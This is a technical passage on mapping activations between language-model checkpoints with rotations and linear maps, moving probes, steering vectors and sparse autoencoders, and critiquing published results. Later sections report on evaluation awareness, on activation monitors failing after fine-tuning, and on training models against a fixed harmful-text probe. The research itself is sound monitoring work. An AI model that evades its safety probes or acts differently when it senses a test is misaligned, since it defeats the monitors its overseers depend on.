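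Checkpoints of one run have the same width, but researchers also compare models of different sizes. Ricci, Biondi and Pernici (2026) work out both cases in *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations*. When the widths differ, the map is still $R = UV^\top$, but it is rectangular, and the singular value decomposition keeps only as many singular values as the smaller width.

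- Going from a narrow model to a wide one, $RR^\top = I$. The map places the narrow space inside the wide one without changing any length or angle.
- Going from a wide model to a narrow one, $R^\top R = I$. The map keeps the subspace that agrees best with the narrow model and discards the rest, so activations can shrink. $R$ still maximises $\mathrm{tr}(R^\top M)$, but it need not minimise the squared error, because the size of $XR$ now depends on $R$.

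*Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses narrow-to-wide maps and keeps them orthonormal to avoid arbitrarily rescaling directions that the data determine poorly.

### Maps with more freedom

Giving the map more freedom cannot raise the error on the data used to fit it, but a good fit then rules out fewer changes between the checkpoints. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sorts the common families of maps by the geometry they preserve. The table orders these families by freedom and adds low-rank corrections.

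| Family | Free parameters | At width 4,096 | Changes that a perfect fit can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | none, only a choice of order | none | relabelled coordinates |
| Orthogonal | $d(d-1)/2$ | 8.4 million | any turn of the features, even away from axes that the gains or Adam make special |
| Scaled orthogonal | one more | 8.4 million | a uniform change of strength as well |
| With a rank-$k$ correction | $k(2d-k)$ more | 0.13 million more at $k = 16$ | any linear change to the part of the activations that the correction acts on |
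| Affine | $d^2 + d$ | 16.8 million | any stretching or mixing of features, and a constant shift |

An affine map has the form $xA + b$. With enough data, least squares gives $A = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$ for the centred matrices, and $b = \mu_Y - \mu_X A$ restores the averages. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert A\rVert^2$, which changes the solution to $(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top Y$. The penalty shrinks the map most along directions with little variance, where noise would otherwise have the most influence. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to prevent overfitting when samples are few. For two checkpoints of one run, shrinking towards zero makes little sense. The penalty $\lambda\lVert A - R\rVert^2$ is a natural alternative, with the solution

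$$A = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}(X^\top Y + \lambda R).$$

This map stays close to the fitted rotation unless the data give good reason to depart from it.

A low-rank correction shows whether the departure from a rotation is confined to a few directions. It is computed by fitting $R$, regressing the leftover error $Y - XR$ on $X$, and keeping only the $k$ directions in which the regression's predictions vary most. In the stretched example, only the second feature has leftover error, so a rank-one correction removes it completely. The linear fit is also perfect, but the correction is more informative because it identifies the feature that changed.

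Researchers disagree about which linear maps a comparison should allow. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues argued that any invertible linear map should count as no change, because the next linear layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues replied that training is not invariant to such maps, and that ignoring them makes all full-rank representations equivalent when there are more dimensions than inputs. Their reply is stronger for transformers, because RMSNorm prevents the next layer from exactly undoing a general linear map.

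A linear map can multiply the feature that faded from length 1 to length 0.6 by $1/0.6$ and fit perfectly, even though the later network receives a weaker signal. A good affine fit on new data is therefore evidence that the information is still linearly available, while a good orthogonal fit also shows that its geometry has stayed nearly the same.

Extra freedom can also reduce accuracy on new data. Ricci and colleagues aligned independently trained image-text models, fitting each map on 12,637 image-text pairs. They then used the maps to search other datasets for the caption matching an image, or the reverse. Averaged over 45 configurations, the right item ranked first 15.4 percentage points less often with affine maps than with orthogonal maps, and 11.3 points less often with ridge maps. Part of this gap may be specific to the set-up, because the search ranks items by angles, which orthogonal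 maps preserve, and because they tried only two small ridge penalties and chose between them on the data used for fitting.

### Moving directions and probes

Steering vectors and probes are converted between checkpoints differently. A map $A$ takes an activation $x$ to $xA$, so it takes $x + v$ to $xA + vA$, and the steering vector $v$ becomes $vA$.

A probe's weights $w$ instead have to give the same reading as before. Writing vectors as rows, the new weights $w'$ must satisfy $(xA)\,w'^\top = x\,w^\top$ for every activation $x$. This requires $w'^\top = A^{-1}w^\top$, or

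$$w' = w\,(A^{-1})^\top.$$

Probe weights are therefore mapped by the inverse transpose of $A$. Multiplying by $(A^{-1})^\top$ gives the same result as multiplying by $A$ for every vector only if $A$ is orthogonal, meaning $A = (A^{-1})^\top$. If $A$ is a rotation times a scale, the two results have the same direction but can differ in length.

The linear map in the stretched example has

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ -3 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (A^{-1})^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ -\tfrac13 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

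A probe with weights $(1, 1)$ outputs 0 on the activation $(1, -1)$, which $A$ maps to $(3, 1)$ at the later checkpoint. The correctly transformed probe has weights $(-\tfrac13, 1)$ and still outputs 0. Multiplying the probe's weights by $A$, as if it were a steering vector, gives $(-3, 1)$ and an output of −8.

A sparse autoencoder needs both rules, because its encoder is applied to activations, like a probe, and its decoder adds up directions. The same distinction applies to the network's own weights. For example, *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) fits the Procrustes map between an original and a modified network, then multiplies the next layer's weights by it.

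Centring also changes the probe's constant term. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, give the correction for a linear classifier, which in the notation here is

$$b' = b + \mu_X\cdot w - \mu_Y\cdot w'.$$

Leaving it out adds the same error to every reading, so the probe still ranks inputs correctly, but its threshold is in the wrong place.

One can also map the later activations back into the early coordinates instead of moving the probe. The two approaches are equivalent for a Procrustes map, because exchanging $X$ and $Y$ turns $R$ into $R^\top$, its exact inverse. Least-squares maps don't have this property. Suppose a feature has the same variance at both checkpoints and its two versions have a correlation of 0.8. The best least-squares map multiplies the feature by 0.8 in either direction, but the inverse of the forward map would multiply it by 1.25. This shrinkage might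 contribute to a result in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), where both ridge and Procrustes maps preserved a probe's ranking of inputs, but the ridge maps missed the probe's target rate of false alarms more often.

### CKA and CCA

*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) measure similarity without giving a map that could move a probe, and both use the same matrix $M$ as the Procrustes fit. Linear CKA is $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2 / (\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert)$. Its numerator is the sum of the squared singular values of $M$, so the largest components dominate it more than they dominate the Procrustes score. CCA first gives every direction equal variance and then finds the pairs of directions, one from each checkpoint, with the highest correlation, so invertible linear changes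 don't affect it. In the stretched example all CCA correlations are 1, linear CKA is 0.62, and the normalised Procrustes score, $\sum_i s_i/(\lVert X\rVert\lVert Y\rVert)$, is 0.87. Ding and colleagues compared the measures on BERT, an older language model, by deleting the weakest components of its last layer until each measure changed by more than it does between random seeds. CKA reached that point only after 97% of the components were deleted, when the accuracy of a sentiment probe had fallen from 80% to 63%. Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and a weighted form of CCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%. But weighted CCA was too sensitive in another test, where it gave the seventh layers of two differently seeded models a lower similarity score than either layer had with any other layer of its own model.

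### How a good fit can mislead

Too few tokens make unrelated activations look aligned. After centring, $n$ tokens span at most $n - 1$ dimensions. If $n$ is no larger than $d$, a linear map can usually fit any $Y$ perfectly, even noise. Orthogonal maps overfit less because they cannot change the dot products between tokens, but they can still overfit. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so a rotation can match a small set of them to almost any other such set. The table shows how much variance random-matrix theory predicts a map will explain when $X$ and $Y$ are independent Gaussian noise and $d$ is large.

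| Tokens per coordinate | Rotation and scale | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 100% |
| 10 | 7% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 1% |

Using 100 tokens per coordinate at width 4,096 takes about 410,000 tokens. Neighbouring tokens in a document share much of their context, so they provide less information than the same number of independent samples.

Testing the map on new data reveals overfitting. With one token per coordinate, the rotation and scale that explained 56% of the variance in the noise used to fit them would explain −56% of the variance in fresh noise. The test text should come from different documents, since a random split of tokens puts near-duplicates in both the fitting and test sets. Testing on another kind of text also shows whether the map works beyond the topics used to fit it.

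Even many tokens do not determine the map well along directions in which the activations barely vary. Truong and Phan tested whether this mattered for their small image classifiers. They kept the fitted rotation on the directions the data covered, replaced it at random on the others, and measured how much the outputs changed. If a conclusion about two checkpoints changes under this test, it depends on a part of the map the data did not determine.

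Squared error also gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so the outlier coordinates described earlier can dominate the fit. Researchers can repeat the fit without the outliers, or *whiten* both matrices first so that every direction has equal variance. But whitening amplifies noise in low-variance directions, and the complete map is no longer orthogonal. In the image-text experiments of Ricci and colleagues, whitening performed 1.8 percentage points worse than ordinary Procrustes.

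Activations with the same overall spread can look as if they share features. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a transformer with about 104,000 parameters, which had been trained to track nested brackets. After a Procrustes rotation, the autoencoder explained 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance in other models trained from different seeds, but it also explained 94% to 98% for Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Most of the high score therefore required no correspondence between features, so a figure like 98% is weak evidence that models share them. The rotation still helped, since without it the autoencoder did worse on the other models than a constant prediction would have.

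Some checks give the same score however bad the map is. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) mapped smaller members of the Pythia family of language models into the 5,120-dimensional space of the largest. They assessed the fits with two scores. Linear CKA rose from above 0.90 for the smallest model to about 0.99, and the correlation between the two models' cosine similarities for pairs of tokens rose from 0.34 to above 0.95. But a map with $RR^\top = I$ preserves every dot product between tokens, so even a random map of this kind would have given the same scores. The scores measure how similar the models' geometries already were. Measuring the error of $XR$ against $Y$ on new data would have tested the maps themselves.

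### Controls

A *shuffled pairing* control shows how much of a fit comes from chance. It refits the map after shuffling the rows of $Y$ and scores it on new data shuffled in the same way. Both matrices keep their covariances, but paired rows no longer come from the same token. A stricter version shuffles only among occurrences of the same word. Word identity can still improve the fit, so the gap between this score and the real one measures similarity in how the checkpoints represent context. This version is especially useful in early layers, where the current token's identity accounts for much of the activation.

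*Covariance-matched noise* is the better control for scores that do not compare tokens in pairs, such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. This control recomputes the score on Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A shuffled fit would be too easy to beat because its rotation is close to random, so the reconstruction fails even if the two checkpoints share only their covariance.

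The best score one can expect from a probe or autoencoder at another checkpoint is its score at the checkpoint where it was trained, called the *same-checkpoint ceiling*. If an autoencoder explains 90% of the variance at its original checkpoint, then explaining 88% at a later checkpoint, after rotation, is nearly a complete recovery. For a probe, the ceiling is its accuracy at its original checkpoint on the same test examples. The alignment error needs a different test, because aligning a checkpoint with itself gives zero error. One can rotate a copy of the activations by a known matrix, add a little noise, and run the whole procedure to see how accurately it recovers that matrix and in which directions it fails.

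A comparison of two checkpoints from the same run also needs the unrotated baseline, $R = I$. If this baseline already explains 94% of the variance, a fitted rotation that explains 95% adds little.

### The size of the rotation

The distance of $R$ from the identity measures how far the basis has turned. Since $R^\top R = I$,

$$\lVert R - I\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(R^\top R) - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,R + \mathrm{tr}\,I = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,R.$$

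The distance is therefore $\sqrt{2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,R}$. The $i$th diagonal entry of $R$ is the cosine of the angle between axis $i$ and its rotated image, so $\mathrm{tr}\,R/d$ is the average cosine. For a random rotation, the trace is typically within a few units of zero at any width, so the distance is about $\sqrt{2d}$, or 11.3 for a width of 64 and 32 for a width of 512.

The ratio $f$ of a measured distance to $\sqrt{2d}$ is easy to misread because the average cosine depends on its square, as $1 - f^2$. A distance half that of a random rotation corresponds to an average cosine of 0.75, or an angle of about 41 degrees, so the axes still point mostly in their original directions.

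When the activations don't vary along some directions, the data don't determine $R$ there, and its distance from the identity can be much too large. For example, suppose two identical checkpoints of width 512 have recorded activations that vary along only 256 directions. The correct map is the identity, but half the singular values of $M$ are zero, so a numerical program can pair up the other 256 directions arbitrarily. The resulting $R$ fits the data perfectly, yet its distance from the identity is about $\sqrt{2\times 256} = 22.6$, or 71% of the value for a random rotation. This can easily happen near the input of a model with a small vocabulary, where the activations take few distinct values.

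Weighting the directions by their variance avoids the problem:

$$\frac{\lVert XR - X\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2} = 2 - \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top X R)}{\lVert X\rVert^2}.$$

This measure is zero for the two identical checkpoints, because directions without variance contribute nothing, and about 2 for a random rotation. A few outlier coordinates can dominate it, as well as the fit. Computing the turn separately for strong and weak directions, and leaving out those with almost no variance, shows which parts of the basis have moved.

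## How much of the change between checkpoints is a rotation?

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, McCann and Dingeto (2026) fitted rotations between checkpoints of a single training run in two cases. In both, a rotation undid much of the change, but a substantial part remained. This direct evidence covers very few checkpoint pairs. Similarity curves and probe directions from other models help show when the change happens, but do not isolate the rotation.

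### One SAE at two Pythia checkpoints

Pythia-70m is a six-layer language model with a residual stream of width 512. EleutherAI, the group that trained it, published checkpoints from throughout its 143,000 training steps. McCann compared the activations at layer 3 after step 3,000, when training was 2% complete, with those of the finished model. The test used an SAE trained on one of these checkpoints:

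- On its own checkpoint, the SAE explained 90.7% of the variance.
- On the other checkpoint, it scored −86%, far worse than predicting the mean.
- After a single Procrustes rotation of the other checkpoint's activations, it scored 73%.

The share of the excess error that the rotation removed depends on the baseline. The rotation reduced the SAE's error from 186% of the variance to 27%, compared with 9.3% on its own checkpoint, so it removed 90% of the excess. But the unrotated SAE is a weak baseline, because its explained variance of −86% is worse than the 0% of a constant prediction. Measured from a constant prediction, the rotated SAE explains 73% of the variance, which is 80% of the 90.7% it explains on its own checkpoint. Its remaining error is almost three times its error on that checkpoint.

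Some of the gain may also come from correcting the mean. McCann centred the activations before fitting the rotation. If McCann then added the mean of the SAE's training activations to the rotated ones, the correction included a shift as well as a rotation. A shift alone can have a large effect, because an SAE's encoder compares each dot product with a learned threshold. McCann did not report a score for correcting only the mean, or for adding an overall scale to the rotation.

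The paper also compares models trained from different random seeds, and checkpoints of a much smaller model that tracks nested brackets and has a stream of width 64.

| Comparison | Explained variance, unrotated | After rotation | Distance of $R$ from the identity | Distance for a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, steps 3,000 and 143,000, layer 3 | −86% | 73% | 16.8 | 32.0 |
| Pythia-70m, different seeds | −211% to 75% | 85% to 99% | 32.0 on average | 32.0 |
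| Bracket model, steps 30,000 and 58,000 | 90% to 95% | 98% to 99.9% | 2.9 to 10.4 | 11.3 |
| Bracket model, independent seeds | −153% to −58% | 96.5% to 98.7% | 10.8 to 11.3 | 11.3 |

The Pythia checkpoints differ by a smaller rotation than the Pythia seeds do, yet the rotation restores less of the SAE's performance. This gap is larger than the table shows, because the scores between seeds were highest in the middle layers, which include layer 3. Two finished models from different seeds may therefore be closer to rotated copies of each other than an early and a late checkpoint of the same model are. This is plausible because finished models have had the same amount of training, and a rotation cannot add features that a model has not learned by step 3,000.

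The rotations fitted between seeds look like uniform random draws. Their average distance from the identity, 31.99, and the distribution of their eigenvalues both almost exactly match the predictions for such draws. This shows that the bases are unrelated, but it isn't evidence that the features match, because a Procrustes fit between two sets of independent noise would also produce a random-looking rotation. Evidence for shared structure has to come from how well the rotated activations fit.

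### What a distance of 16.81 means

McCann describes the distance of 16.81 between the Pythia checkpoints as "about 50% of the SO(d) volume" covered by different seeds, where SO(d) is the space of all rotations in $d$ dimensions. McCann's accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, likewise equates one training run with about half the orthogonal group. But half the distance of a random rotation is very different from half the volume. The formula for the average cosine gives

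$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,R}{d} = 1 - \frac{16.81^2}{2\times 512} \approx 0.72,$$

which corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees.

Rotations as close to the identity as $R$ fill practically none of the space of rotations. The trace of a random rotation in many dimensions behaves almost like a standard normal variable, but the trace of $R$ is about 371. Fewer than one random rotation in $10^{29{,}000}$ has a trace that large.

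The average of 44 degrees also may not describe any particular direction. If 371 directions stayed fixed and the other 141 turned at random, the distance would be $\sqrt{2\times 141} = 16.8$, the same as if every direction had turned by 44 degrees. A probe along one of the fixed directions would need no correction, but a probe along one of the others would be useless. McCann's figures are not enough to distinguish these cases. Weighting the turn by variance, or measuring it separately for strong and weak directions, would distinguish them.

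The sample was probably large enough to prevent much overfitting. McCann collected Pythia activations on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, which gives up to 128 tokens per coordinate. The weakest directions may still be poorly determined and inflate the distance.

### Late training in the bracket model

The bracket model changed much less between its checkpoints. McCann trained it for up to 60,000 steps with a learning rate that fell towards the end, and compared step 30,000 with step 58,000 at seven points in the network. An SAE moved from one checkpoint to the other explained 90% to 95% of the variance without correction, and 98% to 99.9% with the rotation.

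The distance from the identity fell with depth, from 10.4 at the input to about 3 near the output. McCann concludes that the basis drifted most at the input and that the output weights kept it stable in later layers. A distance of 10.4 corresponds to an average turn of 81 degrees. If the directions that carry the activations had turned that far, the uncorrected SAE should have failed, but it explained at least 90% of the variance even at the input.

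Undetermined directions are a better explanation. The model has nine meaningful tokens, and a fixed position code adds at most six more dimensions. After centring, its input activations can therefore vary along at most $8 + 6 = 14$ of the 64 dimensions. If the fit paired the other 50 arbitrarily, they would contribute a distance of about $\sqrt{2\times 50} = 10$, nearly all of the measured 10.4. The basis at the input may hardly have moved. Near the output, a distance of 3 corresponds to an average turn of about 21 degrees, some of which may also come from undetermined directions.

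The contrast between the two models is consistent with the basis rotating quickly at first and then settling, but it cannot establish this, because the models also differ in size, task and number of steps. The Pythia checkpoint result covers only one pair of checkpoints, one layer and one seed. McCann's paper describes it as "a single data point", and the post calls it "the most dubious part of the experiment". The post predicts that a full sweep would show a smooth curve, with smaller rotations closer to the output.

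### What the SAE scores leave open

The high scores in the bracket model are weak evidence about individual features, because covariance-matched noise alone scored 94% to 98%. The checkpoints scored only slightly higher after rotation, at 98% to 99.9%, and mostly lower without it. Most of the improvement from rotation could come from restoring the overall shape of the activations. McCann reports no such baseline for Pythia, so it is unclear how much of the 73% there depends on features that survived training.

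A more direct test is whether the same features respond to the same tokens. McCann ran this test between seeds but not between checkpoints, using one SAE to encode both models' activations on the same text and then correlating each feature's activity in the two models. In Pythia-70m, the average correlation at each layer was 0.01 to 0.08 without rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 with it. Only 15% to 51% of features had correlations above 0.5. In the bracket model, the correlations after rotation were 0.27 to 0.74, against 0.96 to 1.00 for a model compared with itself.

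McCann treats what is left after rotation as a small residual, but a correlation of 0.44 means that one model's feature activity accounts for only about 19% of the variance in the other's. Reconstruction can be much better than this because an SAE with eight times as many features as dimensions can build nearly the same vector from many different combinations of features. A small error in the activation may change which features the SAE uses.

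McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia seed and matched their decoder directions without applying any rotation. In the middle layers, the best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the models' bases differ by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions should instead have a cosine below about 0.2. A decoder has to write in the same frame as the activations it rebuilds, so this conflict isn't resolved by McCann's explanation that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame. The SAEs may have started from the same random dictionary and moved little from it during training. This would need checking before anyone relied on the SAE scores as evidence about features.

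McCann also tested whether models from different seeds rely on the same parts. The bracket model has eight attention heads and two feed-forward layers. McCann replaced each component's output with its average and measured how much the loss rose. After aligning the weights of two models, McCann used the effects in one to predict those in the other. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.52 to 0.69, far below the threshold of 0.99 set in advance. Yet three of the four pairs had almost identical outputs, and their activations fitted well after a rotation.

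These low correlations suggest that two models can behave alike and share most of their activation geometry while relying on their components to different degrees. The estimates are rough because they use only ten components, and matching the wrong heads would also lower the correlations. Checkpoints from one run would give a cleaner test because each head keeps its position and needs no matching, but McCann did not run that test. A later section discusses what such comparisons can show about a mechanism.

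Comparing the weights gave a similar result. McCann searched for a rotation of the stream, together with reorderings and rescalings inside the layers, that would make the weights of two seeds match. The largest mean squared error in any weight matrix stayed at 0.26 or more, against a target of 0.001. Optimising for the weights and activations together made both fits worse. A rotation that aligns activations well is therefore not enough to turn one of these networks into the other.

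McCann moved steering vectors between seeds without rotating them and found that they often had the wrong effect. McCann predicted that rotating them would help, but this remains untested.

### How much a rotation restores for a probe

Dingeto reached a less favourable estimate by measuring whether probes still work. The probes read known facts, such as the name or place in a short story, from a model's activations. The model seems to have been one of the paper's small transformers, which have eight layers and a width of 256 and were trained on stories generated from templates.

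Probes that had worked on the original checkpoint fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, for all three seeds. The information was still there, because an affine map fitted on about 7,000 paired activations, without labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested, three with further training and six between seeds. Dingeto then restricted the map to see how flexible it had to be.

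| Map | Lost probe performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 or 4 | almost none |
| Rotation | about half |
| Non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64 | nearly all |

A non-orthogonal change can stretch, shrink or mix directions, and one of rank 16 to 64 acts on 6% to 25% of the dimensions. The change that affects the probe is therefore fairly concentrated, but it spans more than a handful of directions. Dingeto does not say whether the low-rank change was added to the rotation or used without it. If it was used alone, the probe may need only those 16 to 64 dimensions, and the result is weaker evidence of how the rest of the stream changed.

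Dingeto decomposed the map for only three pairs, two of which compared different seeds. The evidence that a rotation repairs half the effect of further training therefore comes from one pair, as it does in McCann's Pythia experiment.

The recovery of half in one paper is consistent with the 80% or 90% in the other because the papers measure different things. An SAE's explained variance and the Procrustes fit both mostly reflect the strongest directions in the activations. A probe may depend on weak directions that contribute little to either, so it can fail even when the rotation fits most of the variance well.

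Sometimes the information itself disappears. In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with an extra loss that kept the presence of 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations. Newly trained probes could detect the most common of these words with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After 250 steps of ordinary training without the extra loss, new probes reached only 0.83 to 0.85. After 2,000 steps they reached about 0.80, close to the 0.77 to 0.79 for a model trained without the extra loss from the start.

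These probes were trained from scratch at every checkpoint, so a rotation or other invertible linear map could neither have caused the loss of accuracy nor reversed it. This is a special case, since Dingeto had inserted the information artificially, but it shows why a failed probe should be compared with a newly trained one as well as a rotated one.

### When the geometry changes during pretraining

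The geometry of Pythia's activations keeps changing well beyond step 3,000. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) used linear CKA to compare checkpoints of five Pythia models with their final states, looking at what each attention and feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. At 20% of training, about step 29,000, the similarity averaged over layers was 0.7 for attention and 0.8 for feed-forward layers in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but only about 0.5 in the 70-million and 160-million-parameter models. Earlier layers settled before later ones at every size.

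Rotations and uniform rescalings do not affect linear CKA, so a value below 1 reflects a change that neither can remove. McCann studied the 70-million-parameter model, and step 3,000 is a tenth of the way to the point where that model's similarity was about 0.5. It is therefore unsurprising that a rotation did not fully restore the SAE. A rotation may work better in the larger models from 20% of training onwards, but a CKA curve cannot show the size of the rotation, because it would look the same whether the basis had turned by 5 degrees or by 90.

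Diehl Martinez and colleagues also measured the *effective rank* of the matrices that write to the stream. It is high when a matrix's singular values are similar in size and low when a few dominate. The effective rank kept falling during training in the smaller models, especially in later layers, but stabilised early in the larger ones. Rotating the stream leaves singular values unchanged, so a rotation cannot explain the fall in effective rank either.

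The sizes of the weights also suggest that the change between checkpoints is not only a rotation. In *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture tracked Pythia models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The norms of the feed-forward weights rose quickly, peaked between about steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then fell or levelled off. Rotating the residual stream preserves these norms, so it can't explain the change, though a harmless uniform rescaling could explain part of it.

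Conjecture also found that the largest activations in the stream grew rapidly and then slowly declined. This is harder to interpret, because a rotation can also lower the largest coordinate. For the embedding matrix $E$, Conjecture plotted $EE^\top$, which contains the dot products between token embeddings. Its structure settled sooner, appearing early and then staying broadly stable. But a rotation preserves dot products, so the embeddings could still have rotated together.

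### Rotations and other maps in vision networks

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) compared independently trained image networks over their first ten passes through ImageNet. Most of the Procrustes alignment between them appeared during the first pass, before the networks reached appreciable accuracy. The authors attribute this to the shared images and architecture. A good alignment can therefore reflect what any such network learns from the data, and doesn't necessarily mean that two networks have learned to solve the task in the same way.

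These were separate networks, so the result does not show how far one network's basis turns during training, but it does help with choosing a map. Kapoor and colleagues fitted linear maps, rotations and permutations to many pairs of networks, and scored each map by the correlation between its output and the target activations. Rotations did nearly as well as linear maps. Permutations did worse, but significantly better than chance, which suggests that individual units carry some of the shared structure.

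A good rotation fit means something different in an image network than in a residual stream. An image network usually applies a non-linear function to each unit separately, so rotating its units generally changes what it computes. When a rotation fits better than a permutation, the two networks have similar geometry but spread it over their units differently. Unlike two exactly rotated transformers, they are not the same network in different bases, and the next layer of one may not be able to use the other's activations after the rotation.

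On 17 altered versions of the ImageNet images, the early layers stayed as well aligned as on the original images, but the deeper layers were less well aligned. This is a reason to test a rotation between language-model checkpoints on unfamiliar text, particularly in later layers. McCann and Dingeto did not report how their maps performed on a different kind of text.

### After pretraining

Post-training may move directions much less, at least after its first stage. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed one direction through the training of OLMo 3, a family of open models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. They compared four checkpoints:

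- Base, the model after pretraining;
- SFT, after supervised fine-tuning on example responses;
- DPO, after training on pairs of better and worse responses;
- Think, a version trained to reason before answering.

The direction separates prompts that sound like a test from prompts that sound like ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues computed it by averaging the difference in last-token activations across 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in this respect. They then compared the directions from different checkpoints at the layer where the probe worked best, without fitting any map between the checkpoints.

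| Checkpoints compared | Cosine, 7B | Cosine, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, DPO and Think with each other | at least 0.998 | at least 0.998 |
| Base with any of the other three | 0.72 | 0.83 |

A cosine of 0.998 is an angle of less than 4 degrees, so this direction barely changed in the later stages. Between Base and the other checkpoints it turned by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 degrees in the larger one. The smaller model's cosine of 0.72 is not comparable to the identical average cosine in McCann's Pythia experiment, because that average covers all the axes of a fitted rotation rather than a single direction.

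Without a fitted map, the turn between Base and SFT has at least three possible explanations. The whole basis may have rotated, the model may have started to represent the distinction differently, or the prompts may have affected the two models differently. The third is plausible because Heidari and colleagues formatted prompts with a chat template, which fine-tuning teaches a model to use. One could distinguish the first explanation from the others by fitting a rotation between Base and SFT on ordinary text and checking whether it maps the old direction onto the new one. A 44-degree rotation of the whole stream seems unlikely, since McCann cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs transferred between base and chat models with only light fine-tuning.

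Fine-tuning can also shift all the activations together. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to avoid a fixed probe for harmful text. The activations for harmful and harmless text moved together to the harmless side of the probe's boundary but remained separable. Centring the activations before a Procrustes fit removes this kind of shift, so it won't appear in the rotation. This training targeted the probe, so ordinary fine-tuning may produce much smaller shifts.

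A direction's effect can change even when the direction barely rotates. Heidari and colleagues added the OLMo direction to the activations during generation and used another language model to score how clearly the responses mentioned being tested. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest increase in this score grew from one training stage to the next. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the effect hardly changed between SFT and DPO but became stronger in Think. The direction turned by less than 4 degrees across these three checkpoints, so most of the change in its effect must come from something other than its rotation.

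## Can directions found at one checkpoint be carried to the next?

A probe can often be carried to a later checkpoint without new labels, and after light fine-tuning it may need no correction. Results for steering vectors and SAEs are less consistent. Even when a probe still works well at the later checkpoint, the network may no longer use the signal that the probe detects.

### Moving a direction without labels

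Suppose a developer has a probe for an old checkpoint and wants to use it on a new one. The transformation rules given earlier start from a map that takes old activations to new ones. For a probe, it is simpler to fit the map in the opposite direction:

1. Record paired activations from both checkpoints, as for a Procrustes fit, at the layer and token position that the probe reads.
2. Fit a map $xA + b$ that takes each new activation $x$ to the old activation for the same token, and test it on new documents.
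3. Apply the old probe to the mapped activations. If the probe has weights $w$ and constant $c$, its reading is

$$(xA + b)\cdot w + c = x\cdot(wA^\top) + (b\cdot w + c),$$

so the developer can also build the map into the probe, by changing its weights to $wA^\top$ and its constant to $b\cdot w + c$.

4. For a steering vector $v$, fit a second map from old activations to new ones, with matrix $B$, and add $vB$ to the new activations. If the map is a rotation, $B$ is just $A^\top$.
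5. For an SAE, map the new activations to the old space, run the SAE there and map its output back.

These steps need no labels. Each training example is a pair of activations for the same token, one from each checkpoint, and the map is fitted only to bring them close together. Labels were already used to learn the probe's $w$, and they are still needed to check how well the moved probe works.

The method assumes that the old labels are still correct for the new model. This is true of labels for whether a prompt is harmful, which don't depend on the model, but it may not be true of labels for whether the model will refuse. If the map reconstructs the old activations accurately, a refusal probe will predict what the old model would have done, even if the new one behaves differently.

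### Which updates break a probe

Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tested unchanged probes on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, after twelve kinds of update. These included *quantisation*, which stores the weights at lower precision; LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a low-rank correction to the weights; and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. Crossing the models and updates with four monitoring tasks, six layers and five training subsamples gave 2,520 usable combinations, which Duan calls cells.

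| Update | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (three families) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA, applied at runtime | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is meant to preserve what the network computes. The probe's task mattered almost as much as the type of update. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Duan suggests that personal information may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning can displace more easily.

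Most of the information was still present in the updated activations. Duan trained new probes on them in 42 cells, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

The refusal result is weaker evidence than it seems. Fine-tuning a model's refusals barely affected the refusal probe, but that probe's labels come from the prompts. It separates dangerous requests from safe ones that sound dangerous, and fine-tuning doesn't change which requests are dangerous. The experiment doesn't test a probe that predicts what the model is about to do.

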